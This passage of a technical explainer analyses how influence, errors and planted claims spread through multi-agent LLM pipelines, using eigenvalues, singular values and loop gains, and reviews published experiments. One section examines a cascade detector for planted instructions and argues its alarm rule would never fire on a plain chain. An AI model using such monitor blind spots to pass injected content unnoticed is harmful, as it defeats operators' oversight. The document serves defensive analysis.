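If the two agents in every pair influence each other equally, there is a much better limit. *Decay rates for inverses of band matrices* (Demko, Moss and Smith, 1984) proves that when a matrix's nonzero entries all lie near the diagonal, as they do in a two-way chain, the entries of its inverse shrink exponentially with distance from the diagonal, at a rate set by the eigenvalues.

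*Refined decay bounds on the entries of spectral projectors* (Benzi and Rinelli, 2021) gives a short proof that also covers distance on other graphs. If two agents are *d* handoffs apart, any combination of *I*, *W*, *W*², …, *W*ᵈ⁻¹ has a zero in their entry, because no walk that short connects them. We can therefore subtract any such combination from the walk sum without changing the influence between the two agents, and a smaller remainder gives a tighter upper limit on that influence.

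For neighbors in the long chain, *d* = 1 and we can subtract any multiple of *I*. The eigenvalues of *W* lie between −0.6 and 0.6, so those of the inverse lie between 1/1.6 = 0.625 and 1/0.4 = 2.5. In a matrix with equal two-way weights, no entry exceeds the largest absolute eigenvalue. Subtracting *I* leaves eigenvalues between −0.375 and 1.5, so the limit is 1.5, the same as the row-sum limit. Subtracting 1.5625*I* leaves eigenvalues between −0.9375 and 0.9375, which lowers the limit to about 0.94.

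The best choice at every distance gives a limit of *Cq*ᵈ. Let *a* and *b* be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of *I* − *W*. Then

*q* = (√(*b*/*a*) − 1)/(√(*b*/*a*) + 1)

*C* = (1 + √(*b*/*a*))²/(2*b*)

In the chain, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.6, so √(*b*/*a*) = 2, *q* = 1/3 and *C* is about 2.81. The limit declines at exactly the true rate and is always 2.25 times the true influence:

| Distance | Shortest walk | Exact total | Sharper limit | Row-sum limit |
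|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.938 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.313 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0154 | 0.0347 | 0.324 |
| 8 | 0.00007 | 0.00019 | 0.00043 | 0.042 |

Bergermann, Gravili and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-based Katz centralities for spatio-temporal multiplex networks*, calculated the guaranteed rate for several values of the spectral radius:

| Spectral radius | Guaranteed factor per step |
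|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.268 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.627 |
| 0.99 | 0.868 |

The guaranteed factor is always smaller than the spectral radius. When the spectral radius is 0.99, the eigenvector formula's distance factor falls by 1% per step, while the guaranteed limit falls by 13%. The two are consistent because *C* is about 57 in this case, so the limit barely constrains influence between agents that are close together. In a small group, all the agents may be too close together for the limit to be useful.

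Bergermann and colleagues used this decay to save computing time on street and pipe networks whose links break and get repaired. Breakages far apart in the network hardly affect each other, so the software can skip most of their combined effects. On some networks this made the calculation several hundred times faster.

The limit can be far too high when the eigenvalues are unevenly spread. Benzi and Rinelli describe a version for when a few of the largest eigenvalues of *I* − *W* are separated from the rest. It leaves those eigenvalues out of the rate but counts the distance as a few steps shorter. The original limit is also the same for every pair of agents at a given distance. *Non-Toeplitz decay bounds for inverses of Hermitian positive definite tridiagonal matrices* (Frommer, Schimmel and Schweitzer, 2018) develops limits for two-way chains that can vary with the agents' positions.

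### When influence is stronger in one direction

Equal two-way weights are unusual in AI pipelines. A writer may follow a reviewer's corrections closely while the reviewer pays less attention to the writer's reasons. Suppose each author in the 99-chapter manual gives the previous chapter a weight of 0.9 and the next one 0.1.

The spectral radius is still about 0.6, because the eigenvalues of such a chain depend only on the product of the two weights between neighbors, and 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09, the same as 0.3 × 0.3. But the equation for influence on later chapters is now *r* = 0.9 + 0.1*r*², which gives *r* = 1. A change in an early chapter therefore affects every later chapter about equally, apart from those near the end. For influence on earlier chapters, the equation is *r* = 0.1 + 0.9*r*², which gives *r* = 1/9.

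So with a spectral radius of 0.6, influence can fall by two-thirds per step, by eight-ninths, or not at all. You can still tell from the spectral radius that influence dies out over repeated passes, but not how far a change travels before then. In the extreme case of a one-way pipeline, every eigenvalue is zero whatever the forward weights are.

Demko and colleagues also have a limit for unequal weights, which replaces eigenvalues with singular values. The largest and smallest singular values of a matrix are the most and the least that it can stretch any pattern. Shin, Anitescu and Zavala (2021), in *Exponential decay of sensitivity in graph-structured nonlinear programs*, prove a general version for graphs. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and smallest singular values of *I* − *W*, the guaranteed factor is

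(σ₁² − σ₂²)/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

for every two steps of distance. In the chain with weights of 0.3, this is 0.88 for two steps, or about 0.94 for one. The true factor is 1/3 and the row-sum limit gives 0.6, so the more general theorem is much less informative here. In the chain with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the smallest singular value approaches zero as the chain gets longer. The guaranteed decline then disappears, as it should. *Exponential convergence of a distributed divide-and-conquer algorithm for constrained convex optimization* (2025) has another limit of this kind, set by the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

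Shin and colleagues also extend the result to nonlinear problems in which each node's best decision depends on its neighbors'. If the solution is stable enough, the effect of a small change in one node's data declines exponentially with distance. This suggests that influence doesn't have to be linear to fade with distance, but the theorem covers only small changes around a known solution. Language models can copy a judgment outright or ignore it, so we can't assume that the theorem applies to them.

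### Eigenvalues and a test on language models

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* compares numbers of this kind with the behavior of real agents. The experiment used three designs: a one-way chain of twelve agents, a hub in which a judge combined four agents' answers, and a group of four agents that critiqued each other and voted. The agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, updated a small record over twelve steps. The researchers calculated each design's inverse matrix from its diagram, without measuring any weights. They assumed each agent divided its attention equally among its sources and each handoff kept 90% of the influence.

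| Design | Spectral radius of the inverse | Condition number | Total error | Effect of a changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 9.95 | 2,094 | 238 |
| Voting group | 10 | 13.0 | 1,241 | 247 |
| Hub | 10 | 28.6 | 1,184 | 444 |

The order by spectral radius was the reverse of the order by total error, with the chain having the smallest spectral radius and the most error. This counts against the spectral radius less than it might seem to, because total error doesn't measure influence. The last column comes closer to measuring it, because it shows how far the final value moved when the researchers changed an input value by 15. Its order matches that of the condition numbers.

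That match rests on one clear difference, between the hub and the other designs. The chain and the voting group differ by only 9, while results within each design typically varied by about 200 from trial to trial, so 100 trials per design aren't enough to tell them apart. It would also be surprising for a change of 15 to move the result by hundreds. The average error per step was between 99 and 175 without that change, and the agents ran at a temperature of 0.8, so much of the last column may be ordinary variation between runs, which a replica control would measure.

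## One-way pipelines, where every eigenvalue is zero

Every pipeline without loops has a spectral radius of zero, including pipelines that amplify errors at every handoff. So a spectral radius of zero doesn't show that a pipeline is safe, even though it is the lowest value possible.

### Why the weights don't matter

Take a true chain in which an analyst reads a researcher's notes with weight *a*, and a writer reads the analyst's work with weight *b*:

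| *W* | from Researcher | from Analyst | from Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **to Researcher** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to Analyst** | *a* | 0 | 0 |
| **to Writer** | 0 | *b* | 0 |

The only nonzero entry of *W*² is *ab*, the researcher's influence on the writer. *W*³ is all zeros because no walk in this chain has three handoffs.

Suppose *W* has an eigenvector *v* with eigenvalue λ. Then *W*³*v* = λ³*v*. But *W*³ is the zero matrix, so λ³*v* = 0. An eigenvector can't be all zeros, so λ must be zero. This is true for any values of *a* and *b*, whether 0.01 or 100.

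The same proof works for any one-way graph. A walk can't return to an agent it has left, so with *n* agents it has at most *n* − 1 handoffs, and *W*ⁿ = 0. *Acyclic Digraphs and Eigenvalues of (0,1)-Matrices* uses a different argument. It numbers the agents so that each reads only lower-numbered agents, which puts all the weights on one side of the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which are all zero here.

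For unweighted graphs, *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) also proves the reverse, that a graph with a spectral radius of zero has no loops. A spectral radius of zero is therefore good evidence that a pipeline is one-way. It also guarantees a finite walk sum, which we already knew because a one-way pipeline has only finitely many walks. It doesn't show whether influence falls with distance.

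The inverse matrix has the same problem. Its eigenvalues are all 1 for a one-way graph, which is why *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* gives its twelve-agent chain a spectral radius of exactly 1. The spectral radius would still have been 1 if each handoff had kept 10% of the influence or tripled it.

The spectral radius can also depend on how we draw the pipeline. The five-agent example has a spectral radius of 0.55 as an agent graph. If the reviewer returns the draft once, the unrolled graph of the same pipeline has seven calls and no loops, so its spectral radius is zero.

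### Two pipelines that amplify

Suppose six agents form a chain with a weight of 1.2 at each handoff, so each agent exaggerates what it reads. After five handoffs, a change of 1 unit in the first agent's output has grown to 1.2⁵, or about 2.49 units.

Influence can also grow when every weight is below 1. For example, a pipeline might have three agents in each layer, with each agent reading every output from the previous layer and giving each one a weight of 0.5. If one agent in the first layer changes by 1 unit, every agent in the second layer changes by 0.5. Each agent in the third layer reads three changed outputs, so it changes by 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 change in each second-layer agent.

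| Handoffs | Chain, weight 1.2 | Layers of three, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.53 |

In layers like these, whether influence grows or shrinks depends on whether width times weight is above or below 1. If each layer has *m* agents and every weight is *w*, the first handoff passes on an influence of *w*, and each later one multiplies it by *mw*. Here *mw* is 1.5, so influence grows by half with each layer, at least until the outputs reach the end of the scale we are using.

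But the weight usually depends on the width. An agent that averages its inputs gives each one a weight of 1/*m*, so *mw* is 1. In Yang's opinion experiment, five neighbors together had less effect than five separately measured weights would have predicted. Measuring an agent's response to the whole layer is therefore better than multiplying a single weight by *m*.

In the *ValueFlow* experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent read five responses, and the researchers varied how strongly those responses endorsed some value. They measured the agent's sensitivity as the slope of its score against the average score of the five responses. Raising all five inputs by 1 unit raises their average by 1 unit, so the slope measures their combined effect, which is already width times weight.

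The layered test described earlier disturbed a whole layer of five agents. For values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, the rule predicts that 90%, 7% and 0.2% of the disturbance would remain after five handoffs. The results followed the same order. All three cases used the same one-way graph, with a spectral radius of zero.

Averaged over 56 values, the slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. At those rates, three handoffs would leave 3% and 22% of a disturbance. The averages may be too high for a group of near-identical agents, because the five responses in those tests came from agents with different contexts. When the researchers gave all five the same context in a test on Qwen3-8B, the slopes were generally lower.

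Liu and colleagues also tested a chain of a planner, a drafter and a reviser. They gave a value-laden instruction to the planner alone, and the resulting shift hardly faded, shrinking by no more than 0.11 points on a rating scale by the end of the chain.

### Warning signs that can't detect this growth

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the spectral radius as a "global stability indicator", with amplification when it exceeds 1. This makes sense for agents that keep exchanging messages in loops, but a one-way pipeline would always appear stable because its spectral radius is zero.

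*From Spark to Fire* (2026) predicts that errors will amplify early on when βρ > δ, where β is how readily agents pick up errors, ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, and δ is the share of its error an agent loses at each step. In a one-way graph ρ is zero, so the condition can't hold however large β is.

Liu's *Contagion Networks* has the opposite problem. Its matrix has 1s on the diagonal, so a one-way chain should have a spectral radius of 1 whatever the other entries are. Liu reports 1.002 for a chain of three DeepSeek agents, a value the paper classifies as persistent influence. But the product of the coefficients along the chain was only 0.0126, and Liu acknowledges the mismatch.

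Liu also states that a chain amplifies when its largest coefficient exceeds 1. That rule would be wrong even if the coefficients were true handoff weights, because a weight of 1.5 followed by one of 0.2 gives a product of 0.3. They aren't true weights, because they measure how far an agent's preferences moved, not how far they moved per unit of change in the evaluator's preferences.

### The missing eigenvectors

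The formula that Murray-Watters and colleagues derived for social networks splits a change into eigenvectors, so it needs five independent eigenvectors for five agents. The running example has only three, even though it contains a loop.

Its eigenvalues are 0.55, −0.55 and three zeros. The reader reads no other agent's output, so multiplying any pattern by *W* sets the reader's entry to zero. In an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, the reader's entry must therefore be zero, and so must the analyst's, because the analyst reads only the reader. In an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, *W* must turn the whole pattern into zeros, so only the publisher's entry can be nonzero, because the publisher's output is the only one that no agent reads.

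The eigenvalues 0.55, −0.55 and zero have one eigenvector each, and all three eigenvectors have zero entries for the reader and the analyst. No combination of them can represent a change in the reader's notes, so the derivation fails at its first step.

We can still put numbers into the formula because the loop has a main eigenvector. As the previous section showed, the results are 12% too high for the writer, reviewer and publisher, and zero for the analyst, whose correct figure is 0.6. Adding the second eigenvector happens to make the first three exactly right, but the analyst's figure stays at zero, and the only eigenvector left contributes nothing. For a pipeline with no loops, the formula gives zero for every pair of agents.

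### Growth before decay

Missing eigenvectors are an extreme case of a more common property, non-normality. A matrix *W* is normal if *WW*ᵀ = *W*ᵀ*W*, where *W*ᵀ is *W* with every arrow reversed. If the weights between each pair of agents are equal in both directions, *W* is normal.

A normal matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles, so each pattern grows or shrinks without affecting the size of the others. If its spectral radius is 0.6, a disturbance keeps at most 60% of its size at each handoff (measured as the square root of the sum of squares). In a non-normal matrix, some eigenvectors are missing or not at right angles, so a disturbance can grow for a while even if every eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude.

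Suppose two agents revise their own reports over many rounds, and each gives its previous version a weight of 0.8. The second agent also reads the first agent's report, with a weight of 0.5. If we change the first report once by 1 unit, the second report changes as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in second report** | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

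The spectral radius is 0.8, but the change in the second report doubles before it starts to fade, because the second agent keeps most of what it has absorbed while more arrives from the first. After *k* rounds the change is 0.5 × *k* × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹, and at first *k* grows proportionally faster than the power shrinks. *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) finds the same form for processes that run continuously, where a power of time multiplies a decaying exponential.

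In a one-way chain with a weight of 1.2, a change grows at every handoff and reaches 2.49 at the sixth and last agent. It then disappears, because no other agent reads that agent's output. The zero eigenvalues correctly predict that the change will disappear, but users see the sixth agent's output, where the change is largest.

*Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti, 2018) reports strong non-normality in many real networks, including food webs, email networks and citation networks. One of these, the network of citations around Stanley Milgram's 1967 paper, is close to a one-way pipeline because papers generally cite earlier ones. Its largest eigenvalue is zero, but a measure of how fast a disturbance can initially grow in it is 10.48.

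A disturbance that grows only temporarily can have permanent effects. Asllani and colleagues simulated a nonlinear system with two stable states on a non-normal network and on a version with equal two-way links. After a disturbance, the system with two-way links returned to its original state, but on the non-normal network the disturbance initially grew and pushed the system into the other state. Something similar could happen in an AI pipeline if a temporarily exaggerated risk estimate led an agent to cancel an order.

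Non-normality requires some hierarchy as well as one-way links, as *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks* (2024) points out, and it is greatest in one-way graphs. A ring of six agents with equal weights of 1.2 has no hierarchy, so it is normal, and its spectral radius is 1.2. Removing one handoff turns the ring into a chain and reduces the spectral radius to zero, but the remaining five handoffs still amplify a change to 2.49 times its original size.

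If we put the missing handoff back with a weight of 0.001, the spectral radius rises from zero to 0.37, but the first agent's total influence on the last rises by only a quarter of one percent. Asllani and colleagues warn that this sensitivity matters in practice because researchers rarely know link weights exactly and often miss links. A small measurement error in one backward handoff could greatly change the spectral radius while barely changing the influence we want to estimate.

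Eigenvalues and one-way structure are largely separate properties. We can rewrite any matrix in a triangular form, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the one-way part beside them, and then change either part without changing the other. *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks* does this with simulated networks of 200 neurons to measure how long a response stays at or above its starting size.

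### What to calculate instead

In a one-way pipeline, a single pass through the agents in the order they run gives the exact influence of the source. The change in the source is 1. The change in each later agent is the sum of the changes in the outputs it reads, each multiplied by the weight of that handoff. This gives the same totals as the finite sum *I* + *W* + … + *W*ⁿ⁻¹.

The pass is much quicker than listing paths. With three agents in each layer, 19,683 paths connect an agent to any one agent ten layers later, but the pass needs only 84 multiplications to find the influence on all three agents in that layer. Calculating the products along individual paths still helps identify which route carries most of the influence, and so which handoff to check or remove.

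The largest singular value of *W* is the most that one round of handoffs can stretch a set of changes. It equals width times weight in both examples, 1.2 for the growing chain and 1.5 for the layers of three, so it shows the growth that the eigenvalues do not show.

The largest singular value can also greatly overestimate influence over several handoffs. If a chain has weights of 2 and 0.1, the largest singular value is 2, which allows a fourfold increase over two handoffs, but the actual influence is 0.2. We can avoid this by calculating the singular values of the whole inverse. The calculation gives the input pattern that is amplified most, the output pattern that results and the amount of amplification. *Network broadcast analysis and control of turbulent flows* (Yeh, Gopalakrishnan Meena and Taira, 2020) uses this method to find where a small push would spread most through a simulated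 turbulent fluid.

For the five-agent pipeline, the largest singular value of the inverse is about 3. The input pattern it amplifies most pushes all five agents in the same direction, most strongly at the writer and reviewer and least at the publisher. A bias that all the agents share, perhaps because they run on the same model, would have a similar pattern.

### Watching two singular values for signs of an attack

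*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values to detect cascades, in which a planted instruction or error spreads from agent to agent. After every turn, its software estimates an influence matrix that covers four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and runtime behavior such as delays and errors.

Each entry measures how much a sender's activity helps predict the receiver's behavior, beyond what the receiver's own history predicts. Calculating this doesn't require matched runs, so the software can work while the agents are running. But because it measures prediction rather than the effect of an experimental change, two agents that react to the same document could appear to influence each other.

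The software then calculates the two largest singular values. The gap is 1 minus the ratio of the second to the first, so it is zero when they are equal. The software flags the possible start of a cascade when the largest value and the sum of the two both rise and the gap narrows. It also checks for an abrupt change, spread across channels, a strong enough route through the network, or signs that persist over several turns.

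Venkatesh and colleagues tested this on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, running each in four agent frameworks. On AutoGen, with the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of harmless runs, the software caught 87% of attacks. A language model that read the complete record afterwards caught 71%, and the best competing graph-based detector caught 65%. The software raised an alarm within five turns in 79% of attacks and added less than 1% to the running time.

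The figures for debating agents are less clear. The catch rate is 84% in the comparison with other detectors but only 72–76% in the breakdown by benchmark and attack type, so the 84% can't be an average of those results.

Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a wide gap between the two largest singular values as a sign that disturbances die out quickly, and a narrowing gap as a sign that they persist. We can test this on a plain chain, whose singular values are its weights. If all five handoffs in a six-agent chain have the same weight, the two largest values are equal and the gap is zero. But the first agent's influence on the last is 0.00001 when that weight is 0.1, and 2.49 when it is 1.2.

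A group of four agents that all read each other equally has a gap of 0.67, whatever the weight. At a weight of 0.3, the spectral radius is 0.9 and disturbances fade. At 0.4, it is 1.2 and they grow. The gap measures how strongly one pattern dominates the others, but not whether that pattern grows or fades.

The software also causes a problem by rescaling the matrix first. It divides each entry by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the receiver's total incoming influence. In a chain, both totals equal the entry itself, so every handoff becomes 1 and the original weights are lost.

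For any influence matrix, this rescaling makes the largest singular value 1, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The alarm requires that value to rise, but only the constant could then change it. The sum of the two values would also rise exactly when the gap between them narrowed, so the sum and the gap would give the same information. The actual software may work differently, because a version that used only the largest value still caught 61% of attacks, which would be surprising if that value were always about 1.

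The detection results are good evidence that attacks change the estimated matrix in recognizable ways, but not that the gap measures how far influence travels. In a plain chain, the gap is zero before any attack and can't narrow, so the published rule would never trigger an alarm, however far a planted instruction travelled.

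## Feedback loops: when influence grows instead of fading

When an agent's output can return to it, the spectral radius becomes informative again. For a single loop, the loop gain (the product of the weights around the loop) gives the same information and is easier to calculate. If the gain is above 1, a change in an agent's output has grown by the time it returns to that agent.

### The loop gain formula

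The loop in the five-agent example has a gain of 0.3, and unlimited returns multiply the reader's influence on the publisher by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The same series gives the factor for any gain *g* between 0 and 1:

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

This factor rises steeply as the gain approaches 1. If we raise both weights in the loop to 0.9, the gain is 0.81 and the factor is 5.3. The reader's influence on the publisher then rises from 0.339 to 1.88. A change in the notes therefore nearly doubles by the time it reaches the published copy, even though no weight in the pipeline is above 0.9.

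A high gain also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the weights. If the two true weights are 5% higher than the estimated 0.9, the factor is 9.3, and if they are 5% lower, it is 3.7. With the original weights, 5% errors only make the factor range from 1.37 to 1.49.

Influence can grow without any strong handoffs. Suppose the writer has four reviewers, each with the original weights of 0.6 and 0.5. A change in the draft can return through any of them, so their gains add up to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Each round of feedback then adds more than the last, and the total grows without limit.

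That calculation assumes the writer responds to each of four reviewers as strongly as it would to a single reviewer. In Yang's opinion experiment, five neighbors together had only 56% (Claude) or 74% (GPT-5.5) of the influence that their separate weights would have predicted. If the four reviewers' combined influence were reduced by the same proportion, the gain would be 0.67 or 0.89, and the loop would settle. So we should measure the writer's response to all its reviewers at once before concluding that a loop is unstable.

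### What a limit on rounds changes

Most software stops a loop after a set number of rounds. The total is then always finite, whatever the gain. The table gives the factor by which the loop multiplies influence on the writer's latest draft:

| Returns allowed | Gain 0.3 | Gain 0.81 | Gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 3.00 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 3.78 | 9.93 |
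| 10 | 1.43 | 4.74 | 32.2 |
| No limit | 1.43 | 5.26 | no finite total |

Each round of a loop adds more influence than the last if the gain is above 1, and less if it is below 1. That threshold doesn't determine whether a pipeline is safe, because the number of rounds also matters. With one return, a gain of 0.81 is nearly as bad as a gain of 1.2, and the difference becomes clear only after several rounds. For a loop that will run at most twice, the total over two rounds is a better guide than whether the gain is above 1.

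These factors assume that the writer rereads the notes and the analysis for every draft. If the writer worked only from the corrected copy, a loop with a gain of 0.3 would cut the notes' influence by 70% on each return instead of raising it.

An error may also change the number of rounds. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) studies a commercial assistant whose planner can run up to five rounds, choosing each time whether to use a tool, search again or write the answer. The paper unrolls the loop into numbered copies and also defines a threshold for each upstream step, the smallest change in that step's output that alters the number of rounds. If a false figure makes the reviewer send back drafts it would otherwise have approved, part of the error's effect comes from the extra drafts, which handoff weights don't include.

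Nilayam and Nayak also found that individual comparisons varied widely around the average. They divided the change in each receiver's output by the change in its sender's output, and this ratio averaged above 1 for two of the six handoffs they report for this assistant. In those two handoffs, the change shrank in 52–65% of comparisons and grew by more than half in 12–23%, in some cases about sevenfold. Many of the large ratios came from searches in which changing a single word brought back different documents.

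In a loop, unevenness like this can make the average misleading. Suppose each round halves a change 80% of the time and multiplies it by 3.5 the other 20% (invented figures). The average gain is 1.1, so after five rounds the average change has grown by 61%. But in 74% of runs, the change has shrunk to less than a quarter of its original size. The average grows because the change becomes very large in a minority of runs.

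### Loops return corrections too

A high-gain loop amplifies corrections as readily as errors. The combined effect shows up in debate experiments, where agents read each other's answers and revise their own.

The first round of debate often helps a great deal. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) describes agents that turn word problems into mathematical optimization models. On one set of complex problems, a single round raised accuracy from 54.1% to 79.3%. Later rounds added much less, and while they continued to help on one hard benchmark, they could reduce accuracy on simpler ones.

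Extra rounds do little to improve accuracy in other debates. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports roughly flat accuracy, because agents corrected some errors but also gave up some correct answers under pressure from a misleading consensus. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents in later rounds changed from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse. Agents that had kept correct answers in the first round were also less resistant to disagreement after the second. If this pattern holds, agents give more weight to other agents' answers as a debate goes on, and a gain measured in the first round would be too low.

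Long debates end in wrong answers more often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that 24% of debates ended after one round and 37% ran for five or more. About 82% of the one-round debates reached the correct answer, compared with a little under half of the longer ones. Agents probably agree sooner on easy questions, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors. Longer debates also produced 61% of all the correct answers, so stopping every debate after one round could lose many of them.

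Another problem with review loops is that reviewers who see earlier questions and answers drift toward judging the discussion instead of the work under review, according to *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026). This lowers the document's weight and raises the weight of earlier comments. Giving each round's reviewer only the latest draft should prevent this, but the reviewer would also lose any good reasons behind earlier changes.

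The gain depends on the instructions as well as the model. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. The text settled into a stable region of meaning when the instruction was to paraphrase, but kept wandering when the instruction was to negate. A text that settles can still contain errors. If two matched runs settle on different texts, one with the false figure and one without, the figure's influence has lasted even though both loops look stable. To tell whether influence fades, we have to compare the two runs with each other, not each draft with the one before.

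### A threshold that includes correction

The loop's weights describe how far an output moves. We can also ask whether, once one agent adopts a false claim, the number of agents that hold it will grow. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues model this with two probabilities. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that hasn't adopted it gets one chance to do so from each adopter whose output it reads, and each chance succeeds with probability β.

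If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim, its value in the next round is

(1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

where the product covers every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim but at least one neighbor convinced it.

When few agents hold the claim, all these probabilities are small and the expression is close to (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ plus β times the sum of the neighbors' probabilities. This is an ordinary weight matrix, with β for every link and 1 − δ on the diagonal, because agents remember what they adopted. If ρ is the spectral radius of the unweighted graph, the number of adopters eventually changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ per round. It grows if

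βρ > δ

In words, spread times connectedness has to exceed correction. If agents almost never drop a claim, almost any loop meets this condition.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted an agent as an adopter once its output contained the codeword exactly. The table adds the spectral radius and growth factor that follow from their wiring:

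| Arrangement | β | δ | Spectral radius | Growth per round | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |
| Layered, some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0–1.73 | 0.98–2.45 | 82% |
| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 98% |

The decentralized group, in which every agent reads every other, easily meets the condition, since 0.37 × 4 = 1.48 is far above 0.025. The layered group can't meet it because its spectral radius is zero. The paper's appendix describes this group as a one-way chain of five agents, although the name suggests several agents in each layer. The condition therefore predicts a slow decline, but the codeword reached 92% of agents.

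The condition holds in the long run but is little help in predicting what happens over five rounds. With δ = 0.005, an agent keeps the codeword for 200 rounds on average, so the codeword has ample time to travel down the chain before the predicted decline begins. Non-normal matrices allow this kind of growth before decay.

The third arrangement is a chain in which each neighboring pair also had a 30% chance of a backward link. At least one such link appears 76% of the time, and one is enough to meet the condition. Yet fewer agents ended up with the codeword than in the plain chain. Over such a short run, meeting the condition seems to be a poor predictor of how many agents adopt a claim.

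The close fit of the curves is also weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Xie and colleagues chose two parameters to match four points on each curve. They also started every agent in the model at the same probability, so the model ignores where the codeword began. In the chain, the first agent reads no other agent's output, so its probability in the model can only fall from that starting value, even if it was the agent that received the codeword. The codeword also had no meaning, so agents had no reason to reject it, and the low values of δ are weak evidence of how often agents would drop a false claim about the world.

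Where an error starts can matter more than the threshold. In another test, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of one agent in a team of one central agent and three workers. When the notice started in the central agent, the adoption rate was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When it started in a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The spectral radius can't explain this gap because it is the same wherever the notice starts. The main eigenvector gives the central agent a higher score, but only √3 (about 1.7) times a worker's, while the measured rates differ by factors of about 10 and 6. A central agent that discards most of what a worker sends would explain the gap, but a model with a single β for every link can't represent that.

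### Enough links for accuracy, few enough to contain errors

Removing links between agents can limit the spread of errors, but agents also use those links to check their answers against each other. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when a network can support this checking while still containing errors.

Their model follows one false claim and puts each agent in one of four states: it hasn't seen the claim, it has received the claim but not repeated it, it asserts the claim, or it has rejected the claim and still has the correction in view. In the simplest version, the claim starts to spread if

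*q*τρ > 1

Here *q* is the chance that an exposed agent then asserts the claim, and τ is the average number of times an asserting agent exposes each neighbor before being corrected. The left side is roughly the number of new agents that each asserting agent leads to assert the claim, like the reproduction number of a disease.

Checking facts in advance, or rejecting a claim on arrival, lowers *q*. Correcting an agent that already asserts the claim lowers τ, because the agent has less time to repeat it. In the model of Xie and colleagues, an agent holds a claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so β/δ corresponds to *q*τ. For their decentralized group, this makes the reproduction number 1.48/0.025, or about 59. This number describes the start of spread in an unlimited population, not the size of an outbreak in their group, which has only five agents.

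To model accuracy, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbors' answers. If each answer is right 65% of the time and the errors are independent, an agent needs 17 votes to be right 90% of the time. One of those votes is its own, so each agent in a group of 32 needs at least 16 links.

But if every agent has at least 16 two-way links, the spectral radius is at least 16, because it can't be lower than the average number of links. The reproduction number is then at least 16*q*τ. Niu and colleagues set τ to 0.12 and calculate what happens for three values of *q*:

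| Chance that an exposed agent asserts the claim | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | none |

In the last case, 16 links already give a reproduction number of 1.28, so no arrangement of links will work unless the agents become more accurate or better at rejecting false claims. Where a solution exists, the safest network gives every agent exactly 16 links. A hub with extra links would raise the spectral radius without helping the agents that have the fewest.

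The accuracy requirement is probably too easy. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 17 answers from them provide less evidence than 17 independent answers. If their errors overlap enough, no number of links will reach 90%. That would make the conflict worse. The benchmark also has agents vote only once, so it leaves out anything they might learn from each other's reasons.

Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a claim 21,000 times and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents came to assert it. With *q* = 1/3, increasing the number of links from 16 to 30 raised the reproduction number from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%. Some outbreaks therefore occurred with a reproduction number below the threshold of 1, and most runs had no outbreak even when it was above 1. This is because, in a small group, whether the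 first few adopters convince anyone before somebody corrects them depends on chance.

### One budget per link or one per sender

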